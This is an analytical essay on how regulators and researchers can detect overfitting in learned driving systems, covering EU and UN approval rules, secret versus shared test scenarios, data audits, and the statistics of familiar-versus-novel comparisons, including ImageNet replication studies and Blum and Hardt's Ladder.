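The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) publishes guidance on how to apply the regulation. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), an addendum on testing, describes a smaller role for the authority. Most of the tests are the manufacturer's own, and the authority mainly checks that evidence by "agreeing on the test parameter selection" and choosing which tests it will witness or conduct.

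This is noticeably weaker than the regulation, under which the authority defines the combinations and conducts or witnesses at least the listed tests. If the authority and the manufacturer agree on the values, the manufacturer knows them before the test and could overfit to them. The addendum is voluntary and the regulation prevails wherever they conflict, so an authority may still choose the values by itself. But the JRC wrote the addendum to make practice across the EU more uniform, and an authority that withholds the values may be the only one doing so.

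Unseen scenarios have a smaller role because an authority could not verify an acceptable level of risk on a test track. The regulation's example of such a level is one death per ten million hours of operation. The authority has to rely on the manufacturer's evidence and check a sample of it. A sample chosen without warning would still be a better check on that evidence than one agreed in advance.

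The addendum treats unfamiliar places similarly. The evidence must cover every location in the ODD, but the authority doesn't have to test the vehicle in each EU country where it will operate. When a manufacturer adds a location, the authority has to amend the approval, "possibly leading to complementary tests". Planners can perform much worse in a new city, so this would be a natural time for an unseen test, but the guidance makes it optional.

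### The 2026 amendment on valet parking

Under the original scheme, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting that limit for self-parking cars and adds detailed tests for them.

Under the amendment, the manufacturer instead selects the relevant scenarios from a list, according to the ODD, and the authority sets the pass criteria. If the authority asks for additional scenarios within the ODD, the manufacturer "shall" run them, whereas the 2022 text uses only "can". The amendment's wording on unseen scenarios is therefore stronger, but it applies only to valet parking at no more than 30 km/h.

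A manufacturer can still know a lot about one of the listed tests in advance. In this test, the testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, for example behind a bend or within the first metre of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, so its engineers know both the object and its approximate positions. The authority may require further conditions, and would need to do so to find a system that recognises only the declared object.

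### Learned software in the EU rules

The original regulation requires something close to a check on generalisation, but for the simulator. A manufacturer that uses virtual tests must validate its simulation tools on enough scenarios to ensure that they perform the same way in others. It must also document the data used to validate the simulation models and the procedure for fitting their parameters. The regulation has no equivalent requirement for the data used to train the driving system.

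It mentions learning algorithms only for systems that keep learning, whose manufacturers must document how the data is processed. This requirement doesn't cover a network that is trained in advance and then frozen, which is the usual arrangement. The EU's AI Act has rules on training and test data, but they don't apply directly to vehicles, which the Act leaves to type-approval law.

An authority could still ask about training. The manufacturer must show how it arrived at the system's logic during development and open confidential safety analyses to inspection, for instance at its offices. An authority might read these duties as covering a learned planner's training data, but a manufacturer might disagree because the text doesn't mention such data.

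The JRC's first guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), leaves a related gap. It describes a way to estimate collision risk by running the current software in simulation against complete recordings of earlier test drives. If the developers trained the software on the same drives, the estimate will probably be too low, but the passage doesn't recommend keeping the recordings out of training. It recommends varying the near-failures that the method finds and adding them to later tests, which is sensible for improving the system but also makes those scenarios familiar.

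The EU rules come closest to measuring a generalisation gap after the vehicle goes on sale. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that the manufacturer must report each year on safety in service and show that it is consistent with the performance assessed before launch. This compares test results with results in traffic, which nobody could have memorised. It is a good check on the whole approval, but it reveals an overfitted system only after the public has been exposed to it.

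### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum that oversees the working party GRVA, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States and other countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object within six months.

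The UN Regulation and the GTR both rest on a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records that Japan's representative made the same point to WP.29. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

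A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its vehicle avoids pedestrians on city streets, argue that it has tested a representative range of crossings, and submit 10,000 simulated runs as evidence. The runs are strong evidence only if the manufacturer held those scenarios out of development, which a reviewer can learn only by asking how they were used.

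The lack of a fixed test procedure helps prevent overfitting, because engineers have no set test to tune the vehicle to. But it also gives the manufacturer more control over the evidence, and its developers are the most likely to have used a test scenario before. A weak reviewer could accept 10,000 scenarios the developers had already used, whereas a small fixed test would at least have been independent.

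The GTR calls for evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, as summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). Each provides a different kind of unseen scenario. Simulation can supply thousands of new combinations, and a track can stage a few dangerous ones with a real vehicle. On public roads, nobody controls what other road users do, so every drive through traffic is new in detail, although most of it is easy. The manufacturer must also show that its methods are credible in all three settings, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

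Authorities can require demonstrations, audits or additional testing beyond the submitted evidence, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the GTR. Countries will probably differ in how far they use this power. China's representative told GRVA that China's national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

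Much will depend on a guidance document that is still a draft. Its subjects include the credibility of simulations and "confirmatory testing", in which an authority runs tests to check the manufacturer's evidence, according to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). UNECE's short summary of the draft does not mention overfitting or the separation of training data from test data, but a summary of that length would leave out many things. WP.29 was due to consider a revised version in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In October the European Commission presented a list of open questions on testing, including how manufacturers should generate evidence for the safety case (UNECE). A sentence on held-out scenarios would fit in either document.

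In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the draft rules' definition of other road users. GRVA's experts noted that the draft already described animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether the change would require vehicles to respond to insects. They postponed the decision. Because the draft already covers animals' behaviour, a test with a deer would have a basis in it whatever they decide about the definition.

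### The UN's separate work on AI

GRVA has a separate process for AI in vehicles in general, which produced the considerations paper and then, in 2025, the informal group. The group's programme now includes a proposal on assessing datasets and a plan to look at end-to-end systems.

Assessing datasets is the more direct way to check for overfitting, provided that the assessor compares the datasets with each other as well as checking the quality of each. The assessor would have to search the training data for near-copies of the test scenarios, as mapping researchers did with streets.

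Unseen tests are more important for end-to-end systems. Such a system may not output whether it detected a pedestrian, so the tester has to infer more from how the vehicle drives.

The GTR's drafters also discussed AI. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a paper clarifying the draft's "statement on use of artificial intelligence", which had reached at least its second revision. For now, the vehicle approval rules are separate from the AI group's work, and the rules were finished first.

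### Secret scenarios or a shared catalogue

Britain has tried sharing scenarios through MUSICC, the Multi-User Scenario Catalogue for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. The Connected Places Catapult, an innovation centre, developed it for the Department for Transport as a common library of scenarios for approval. The French proposal for secret randomised scenarios came from the worry that an AI would learn any catalogue.

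The usual argument for sharing test scenarios is that manufacturers spend years on a vehicle and need to know what it will have to do. Outsiders can also check public scenarios for flaws, such as a situation in which no driver could have stopped in time. And if a crash reveals a dangerous situation, a shared catalogue makes it known to every manufacturer. Keeping that situation secret so that it remains useful as a test would be hard to defend if it led to a second crash.

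Equal treatment matters even more in the EU, where an approval from one country is valid in the others. If each authority set its own secret tests, manufacturers would have a reason to apply to the most lenient one. When there are only a few tests, the result also depends more on luck. If two vehicles can each handle 90 per cent of possible scenarios and must each pass five random ones, each has a 59 per cent chance of approval. If the draws are independent, the two vehicles will get different verdicts almost half the time.

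Testing at hidden values reveals faults that a published catalogue misses. A vehicle that passes at every published value but fails in a fifth of the range between them would always pass the published test. Five tests at random values in that range would catch the fault 67 per cent of the time, and ten would catch it 89 per cent.

Scenarios are also hard to keep secret once they have been used. The manufacturer sees a scenario as soon as its vehicle has faced it, and technical services work for many manufacturers. A manufacturer whose vehicle fails must be able to challenge the result, so the authority can't withhold the details afterwards. A secret library would therefore need constant additions, and small authorities may not have the staff for that.

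Authorities could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the scenario classes, the ranges of values and the rule for passing, then drawing the specific values only after the manufacturer has frozen the software. The cut-in formula in the EU regulation already allows this. Manufacturers would know the standard, and every applicant would face the same distribution of difficulty. Applicants would not need identical scenarios, as they would if cars were being ranked, provided there were enough draws to limit the effect of luck. A catalogue like MUSICC could then hold the classes without revealing the test values.

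This wouldn't show how a vehicle handles a class it has never encountered. To test that, an authority would have to withhold a few classes and accept disputes over what a careful driver would have done. It could start with cases where a failure would be hard to dispute, such as a vehicle driving at full speed into an obstacle in plain view.

### Auditing the data or testing the vehicle

An authority can look for overfitting in the manufacturer's records or in the vehicle's behaviour. The table compares what each can find.

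| Problem | Audit of data and records | Black-box test in unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test scenarios | Copies and near-copies, if the records are complete | A worse result, but not the reason for it |
| Choosing versions by test score | The number of versions and attempts, if the manufacturer kept a log | A lower score in newly drawn scenarios |
| Engineers tuning to a protocol | Little in the training data, perhaps more in design records | Failures at unpublished values |
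| A learned shortcut | Missing variety, such as no pedestrians in pairs | Errors where the usual cue is missing or misleading |

Auditors can examine far more situations than a test track can stage. They can also find out which scenarios were familiar to the network, which a black-box tester can only guess. But they can't predict from the training data how a network will drive, because two networks trained on the same recordings may rely on different cues, and a network doesn't always fail in situations that the data barely covers.

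Audits are also expensive and easy to obstruct. Training sets are huge, contain trade secrets and personal data, and change with every version. If a planner is built on a pretrained model, the manufacturer may not have records of the training data. The same problem arose during the development of Fail2Drive.

A black-box test works for any design and measures whether the vehicle hits the pedestrian, which is what the public cares about. Its weakness is the small number of runs.

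Testing on unseen scenarios and searching the training data for matches would each be more useful if done in the right order. The manufacturer first freezes the software. EU law already requires an identifier for the approved version, which would help the authority to confirm that nobody had retrained it between runs. The authority then draws the scenarios and runs them. It asks the manufacturer to search the training and tuning data for close matches only after the runs, so the request can't reveal the scenarios in advance. Scenarios with close matches count as familiar and the rest as novel, and the authority can calculate the generalisation gap from the scores on the two groups.

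The search would be simplest for a planner that works from object positions, because speeds and distances are easy to compare. For camera images, the manufacturer and the authority would first have to agree on what counts as a close match. The authority should also do its own check of part of the search, since the manufacturer has an interest in reporting that every scenario was new.

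## How to tell overfitting from a harder test or from chance

Even if a tester has correctly sorted scenarios into familiar and novel, a car may perform worse in the novel ones for reasons other than overfitting. The novel scenarios may be harder, or the difference may be due to chance. Testers can estimate both effects, but most scenarios on a test track get only a few runs, so chance can create or hide a large gap.

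### Two runs and a third

Suppose a car succeeds in 60 per cent of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. It passes two runs out of two with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. The UN rule for emergency braking, which UTAC copied for its robustness tests, allows a third run if one of the first two fails. If p is the success rate, the car then passes with probability

p² + 2p²(1 − p)

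For p = 0.6, this comes to 65 per cent.

| True success rate | Passes if both runs must succeed | Passes if a third run can make up for one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 97% |
| 80% | 64% | 90% |
| 60% | 36% | 65% |
| 40% | 16% | 35% |

Under the lenient rule, a car that succeeds in 90 per cent of runs in a familiar scenario and 60 per cent in a novel one passes both tests 63 per cent of the time, so the testers usually see no gap. Under the strict rule, a car that succeeds in 90 per cent of runs in both scenarios passes one test and fails the other 31 per cent of the time, so the testers see a gap that doesn't exist. Regnier and colleagues planned two runs of each random scenario, which is too few to tell these two cars apart.

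Ten runs are better than fewer, but the car's true success rate remains quite uncertain. The Golf passed all ten behind the ordinary cyclist, and a car with a true success rate of 74 per cent would do that in about one of every 20 sets of ten runs.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Testers commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. This second figure is the power of the test. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates in familiar and novel scenarios, and p̄ their average. The number of independent runs needed in each group is about

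n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent.

Distinguishing a pass rate of 90 per cent from one of 60 per cent takes about 32 runs in each group. Distinguishing 90 from 80 per cent takes about 199, and 90 from 85 per cent nearly 700, because the formula for the number of runs divides by the square of the gap. At ten minutes a run, comparing 90 with 80 per cent would take more than eight working days on a test track. Track tests can therefore detect a large drop in performance, but measuring a moderate one requires a simulator.

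### Why matched pairs need fewer runs

Testers can save runs by matching each novel scenario with a familiar one in the same place and traffic. They then look only at whether the result changed within each pair. Here is an invented result for 80 pairs:

| | Passed the novel scenario | Failed the novel scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the familiar scenario | 63 | 9 |
| Failed the familiar scenario | 1 | 7 |

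The car passed 72 of 80 familiar scenarios (90 per cent) and 64 of 80 novel ones (80 per cent). McNemar's test excludes the 70 pairs in which both results were the same, since they don't show whether novelty helped or hurt. In the other ten pairs, the car failed the novel scenario nine times and the familiar one once. If novelty made no difference, the car would be equally likely to fail either scenario in each of these pairs. The probability of a split of nine to one or more uneven, in either direction, would then be 22/1,024, or about 2 per cent. A tester who ignored the pairing and compared only the two pass rates would get a probability of about 8 per cent and could not rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

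If pairs behave as they do in this table, about 96 of them give an 80 per cent chance of telling 90 per cent from 80 per cent. Without pairing, the same chance requires 199 runs in each group. Pairing requires fewer runs because the two results in a pair tend to agree. When the result on a familiar route is unrelated to the result on its partner, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

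When the results are scores rather than passes and failures, a paired t-test can be used in the same way. It compares the average difference within pairs with how much the differences vary. Small differences at the top of a ranking are often due to chance. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied the test to a competition for software that predicts the quality of photographs. Even with 8,400 test examples, only two of the entries ranked second to tenth differed reliably from the top one after correcting for the number of comparisons.

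### Runs that pass or fail together

These calculations assume that runs are independent, but in driving tests they often aren't. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, five for each of 44 types of scenario. The planner that Löwens and colleagues ran on memories instead of camera images completed 21 of the 220 without a fault, including all five of one type, in which another car joins a motorway from a slip road. It succeeded there by always slowing down before the merge. If each route were an independent test with a 9.5 per cent chance of success, the probability of completing all five routes in any of the 44 types would be about 1 in 3,000. The benchmark therefore contains fewer than 220 independent tests, though probably more than 44.

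Scenes cut from the same drive also resemble each other, so Poh and colleagues resampled whole drives. They drew drives at random, with repeats, recalculated the gap, and did this 2,000 times to see how much it varied. DiffusionDrive's loss of 6 points on the geographic split has a 95 per cent interval of 4.7 to 7.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The intervals are much wider where there are few drives. Leaving Pittsburgh out of training lowered the same model's score by 19.4 points on 174 recorded Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM's second version, but those scenes come from only 19 drives and the interval is 12 to 29. With so few drives, the small rise that Löwens and colleagues found in Pittsburgh could easily be noise.

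Chance also affects training, which starts from random numbers, so the same recipe produces a slightly different model each time. Poh and colleagues trained Latent TransFuser three times with data from Pittsburgh and three times without. Depending on which two models they compared, leaving Pittsburgh out lowered the score there by 5.4 to 14.8 points. A researcher who claims that a method overfits has to account for this variation, and running one trained model several times, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did, doesn't measure it. An authority that approves one frozen version can ignore the variation, because people will ride in that version.

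### The rebuilt image tests

When a test has thousands of examples, chance no longer explains a large drop in score, but a harder test still can. The best-documented case comes from image recognition, where researchers had spent about a decade improving their models on the same two test sets. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They followed the original procedures closely, using the same image sources and giving the people who checked the labels the same instructions.

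Every model did worse on the new images. The table shows the percentage of images that the best model and an older one classified correctly on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, where the older model is AlexNet.

| Test and model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, older model | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
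| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that researchers tuning their models to the old test images was an unlikely cause of the lower scores. If tuning had been the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since they came after the most rounds of tuning. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and the better models lost less. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

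Recht and colleagues also showed how easily difficulty can change. At least ten online workers had judged whether each candidate photograph for ImageNet showed the right object. When the researchers used the photographs that workers had picked most often, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. When they used photographs that workers had picked as often as the original ones, it was 12 points lower. All the photographs were correctly labelled and came from the same pool.

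Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was faulty. Ten answers give only a rough measure of how clear a photograph is, so an unclear one sometimes scores well by luck. The pool of new candidates contained more unclear photographs than the original test did, so more of them got in this way. When 40 workers judged each photograph, an average of 85.2 per cent picked each original image and 80.7 per cent each new one, although Recht and colleagues had measured 71 and 73. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 points lost.

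A driving tester could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a reference driver passes each published crossing 95 per cent of the time. The tester wants new crossings that are just as easy, and has a pool in which the driver's pass rate is 95 per cent on half the crossings and 60 per cent on the other half. The tester runs the driver three times on each crossing and keeps those it passes every time. About a fifth of the crossings kept will be hard ones that the driver passed by luck, so its true pass rate on the new set is 88 per cent. A car with the same abilities would show a gap of 7 points between the published and new crossings without any overfitting. To find the error, the tester has to run the reference driver again after selecting the crossings.

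#### What a stable ranking leaves open

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could have made every model lose about the same number of points on the new test, which would leave the ranking intact. Something similar happened with the four driving planners that Poh and colleagues tested. They ranked in the same order on both splits, even though the three with sensors had benefited from memorising places. But DiffusionDrive's lead over Latent TransFuser shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points, while DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3.

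A ranking can also change without overfitting. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on NAVSIM with clear images and with simulated snow, and 17 of the 55 possible pairs of models changed order. Snow is a distribution shift, and some models may cope with poor images better than others. A ranking is therefore useful evidence about the test as a whole, but a weak basis for judging any one system.

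### Subtracting the extra difficulty

A reference driver gives a more direct estimate of how much of a gap comes from difficulty:

corrected gap = (system's familiar score − its novel score) − (reference's familiar score − its novel score)

If a car's score falls from 95 to 60 per cent and the reference's falls from 90 to 70, the drops are 35 and 20 points, a difference of 15. That difference may come from overfitting or from a distribution shift that affects the car more than the reference. It is also less certain than either drop because it depends on four measured scores. With 100 independent scenarios behind each score, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true difference could be close to zero. Four times as many scenarios would halve the margin.

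The results of Poh and colleagues allow a rough check of this correction, with the blind Ego-MLP as the reference. One comparison tested each version of a planner on its own split's test set, so the drop in score combined the effect of memorised places with a change in difficulty. The other tested both versions on the same scenes, which kept the difficulty equal. Ego-MLP gained 2.3 points in the first comparison and lost 1.5 in the second.

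| Planner | Drop between the two test sets | The same, corrected | Drop on the same scenes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 2.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Latent TransFuser | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| DrivoR | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

For the first two planners, the correction gives almost exactly the loss that the better experiment found. For DrivoR, it gives about twice the loss found in that experiment. A single subtraction therefore seems able to reveal a hidden loss, but it only roughly estimates the size.

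#### What makes a reference valid

The reference driver must have had no special exposure to either set of scenarios. Fail2Drive's rule-based planner is unsuitable because its developers extended it to solve the novel routes, and conventional cars tuned to the published tests are only partly suitable. If the reference has also overfitted to the familiar scenarios, the subtraction removes some of the overfitting the tester is looking for.

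The reference also needs to be about as good as the system. The CIFAR-10 results show why. The best model lost 2.9 points and the older one in the table 12.5, so with the older one as the reference, the best model's corrected gap would be minus 9.6 points. Recht and colleagues offer a simple explanation, in which every image has a difficulty, every model has a skill, and

chance of a correct answer = Φ(skill − difficulty)

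Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises steeply in the middle and flattens near 0 and 1. So the same increase in difficulty that lowers a strong driver's score from 98 to 94 per cent lowers a weaker driver's from 85 to 70.

A tester with several references can avoid the problem by plotting their novel scores against their familiar ones and drawing a line through the points. For CIFAR-10, the line is

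new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

so a model with 95.9 per cent on the original test should get about 89 on the new one. One such model got 89.7. A model that got only 80 would be nine points below the line, and its developers would have something to explain.

Comparing a system with humans instead of other machines can change the result. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for models as on the original images. The models' drop in accuracy is therefore almost as large when measured relative to people, but it nearly disappears relative to other models. For driving, other systems are the better reference for checking whether one developer overfitted to the test. But if all the systems trained on the same few simulated scenarios, they may share a weakness that only a comparison with human drivers would reveal.

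### Many models on one test

Developers rarely test a single model, and the best score of many is partly luck. Blum and Hardt give the standard formula for how far off the scores can be. If k models are fixed before anyone sees the test, then with 95 per cent confidence every measured success rate lies within

margin = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n))

of the true one, where n is the number of independent test cases. This combines Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error for one model, with an allowance for the number of models. For 220 independent routes, the margin is about 9 points for one model, 14 for a hundred and 17 for ten thousand. If the routes of each type always passed or failed together, n would be 44, and the margins for one model and for a hundred would be 20 and 31 points.

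The formula is cautious because it holds for any success rate, and chance typically inflates the best score by less. If a hundred models all have a true success rate of 80 per cent and make unrelated mistakes on 220 independent routes, the best will score about 87 per cent on average. The inflation would be smaller if the models shared most of their mistakes, as similar models tend to.

Researchers can also inflate a score by having a single model propose several plans for each scene and counting only the one that scores best against the recorded outcome. Fu and colleagues criticise papers that do this, since a car on the road can't choose a plan by an outcome it doesn't yet know. With six plans, the practice added 0.90 to 1.34 points on NAVSIM, where the scores of the five best earlier methods spanned only 0.83 points. Much of the gain has little to do with better driving. For one model,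 42 per cent of the gain came from about 1 per cent of the scenes, in which the best and worst plans stayed within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points.

#### Why tuning can do more damage than selection

The formula no longer applies when developers use one score to decide what to try next. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack on a competition in which entrants submit lists of yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random lists, keeps those that happen to get more than half right, and combines them by majority vote, which adds up their slight accidental agreements with the hidden answers. The final entry scores well on the test but no better than chance on other data.

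The false improvement grows with the square root of the number of entries, so a hundred times as many entries can make it ten times as large. For models fixed in advance, the margin rises only from 14 to 17 points when the number of entries goes from a hundred to ten thousand. Developers don't submit random driving plans, but one who tries thirty small changes and combines the twelve that raised the benchmark score is doing something similar in good faith.

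Image recognition may have avoided overfitting to its test sets because researchers took notice only of clear improvements, or because their models were too alike for selection to matter much. Recht and colleagues suggest both explanations but can't tell which is right. The first may not hold for driving, because the leading methods on NAVSIM are now less than a point apart. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes the standard NAVSIM test as largely saturated. Researchers can avoid selecting models by test score with little extra effort. For the harder second version of NAVSIM, the same paper averages results over five training runs, each taken at the end of training, with no selection by test score. Fu and colleagues chose their training recipes on 4,000 scenes from separate drives and used the standard test only for evaluation.

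#### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

An organiser who keeps the test on a private server can also limit what each score reveals. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the entrant learns nothing from small accidental gains. One version sets the margin automatically:

margin = standard deviation of the differences between the two entries / √n

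For two driving models whose results differ on one route in eight, this comes to about 2.4 points on 220 routes. In a simulated attack on a test with 4,000 answers, the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce, while the ordinary leaderboard's error grew rapidly with the number of entries. The protection weakens if entrants open several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

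*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for measurements other than leaderboard rank. The developer tells a server what to measure, and the server measures it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the results are close, the server returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ, the developer has overfitted, and the server returns the held-out result with random noise added. The server stops answering after a set number of such cases.

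Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 held-out examples with random labels, which no program can predict more than half the time. An analyst who used an ordinary held-out set both to help choose 500 variables and to score the result got an accuracy of over 63 per cent. With the new method, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50 per cent.

Neither method would help with a public benchmark like Fail2Drive. They suit private tests such as CARLA's leaderboard, but a driving test with a few hundred routes has far less data than these experiments used. To protect it, the organiser would have to use wide margins or answer few questions, and drawing new scenarios may be simpler.

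### Retraining with one class left out

The strongest way to find the cause of a gap is to change the training and keep the test the same. The developer trains one version on every scenario class and another without, say, two pedestrians crossing from opposite sides, and tests both on the same two-pedestrian crossings. Suppose the first avoids 92 per cent of collisions and the second 65. The scenarios are identical, so difficulty can't explain the 27-point gap. To measure how much of the gap comes from having less data, the developer trains a third version with the same number of scenarios removed at random from all classes. If it avoids 90 per cent, about 25 points come from the missing class, and the system has learned little about pairs of pedestrians from the other classes.

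When testers have already found a failure, the developer can run the reverse experiment, which adds examples of the failed class to the training data and then tests the system on new examples of it. If the score rises only in that class, the system lacked examples and has now memorised another pattern. If it rises in related classes too, the system has learned something more general. If it doesn't rise, the sensors or the design of the network may be the cause.

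Fu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with image faults instead of traffic situations. Their planner lost an average of 2.20 points when the camera images were blurred or darkened. Training on both faults reduced the loss to 0.38. When they trained on darkening alone, the loss was 1.96 points higher under blur than with training on both faults. It was also 1.08 points higher under motion blur, which neither version had trained on, so training on one kind of blur had helped with another. Training on both faults did almost nothing for images with heavy compression or random noise. Leaving out darkening instead of blur made little difference to robustness, so the planner needed examples of blur much more than examples of darkening. These comparisons come from single training runs, and a loss of about a point could change if the team repeated them.

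Poh and colleagues also compared their two versions of the planner on scenes that only the original version had trained on. The original's advantage was about 7 points, almost the same as on unseen scenes from places that its training drives had passed. Training on the exact scene added very little to training on the same street, which is good evidence that the planner overfitted to places rather than to individual scenes.

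#### Why outside testers can rarely do this

Retraining requires the training data, the code and a lot of computing, and each version needs several training runs to average out chance. Retraining can be difficult even when the system is published. Fu and colleagues tried to retrain the driving model AutoVLA, whose developers report 89.11 points on NAVSIM, but the first stage of training reached only 77.95. The team did not run the second stage because they didn't have the developers' intermediate version to compare theirs with.

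For a car on sale, only the manufacturer can do the retraining experiment. An authority could ask for it in one or two scenario classes, but the retrained network would not be the one in the car. The result would show how the manufacturer's training method generalises, which is useful in a safety case but can't replace a test of the approved version.

### When there is no gap

A gap of zero between scores on familiar and novel scenarios can mean that the car drives equally badly on both, or that the novel scenarios were not novel enough. In NAVSIM, 83.8 per cent of the scenes set aside for validation lie within 4 metres of a training scene. A developer who compared training and validation scores there would mostly be comparing results from the same streets, and could miss a planner's reliance on memory.

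The novel scenarios may also be easier, which can cancel out a real loss in performance, as it almost did for Latent TransFuser. The test may also not require the skill in question. Löwens and colleagues ran their planner without current camera images on another simulator, HUGSIM, and it scored 32.2, against 36.4 for the version with cameras. HUGSIM's 87 scenarios come from 12 routes, most of them straight. If a planner did equally well on new routes of that kind, the result would show very little about how it reacts to traffic.

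Finally, a tester may miss a real gap because there were too few runs. If a car passes 45 of 50 familiar scenarios and 45 of 50 novel ones, the measured gap is zero, but the 95 per cent margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the tester would need about 280 scenarios in each group.
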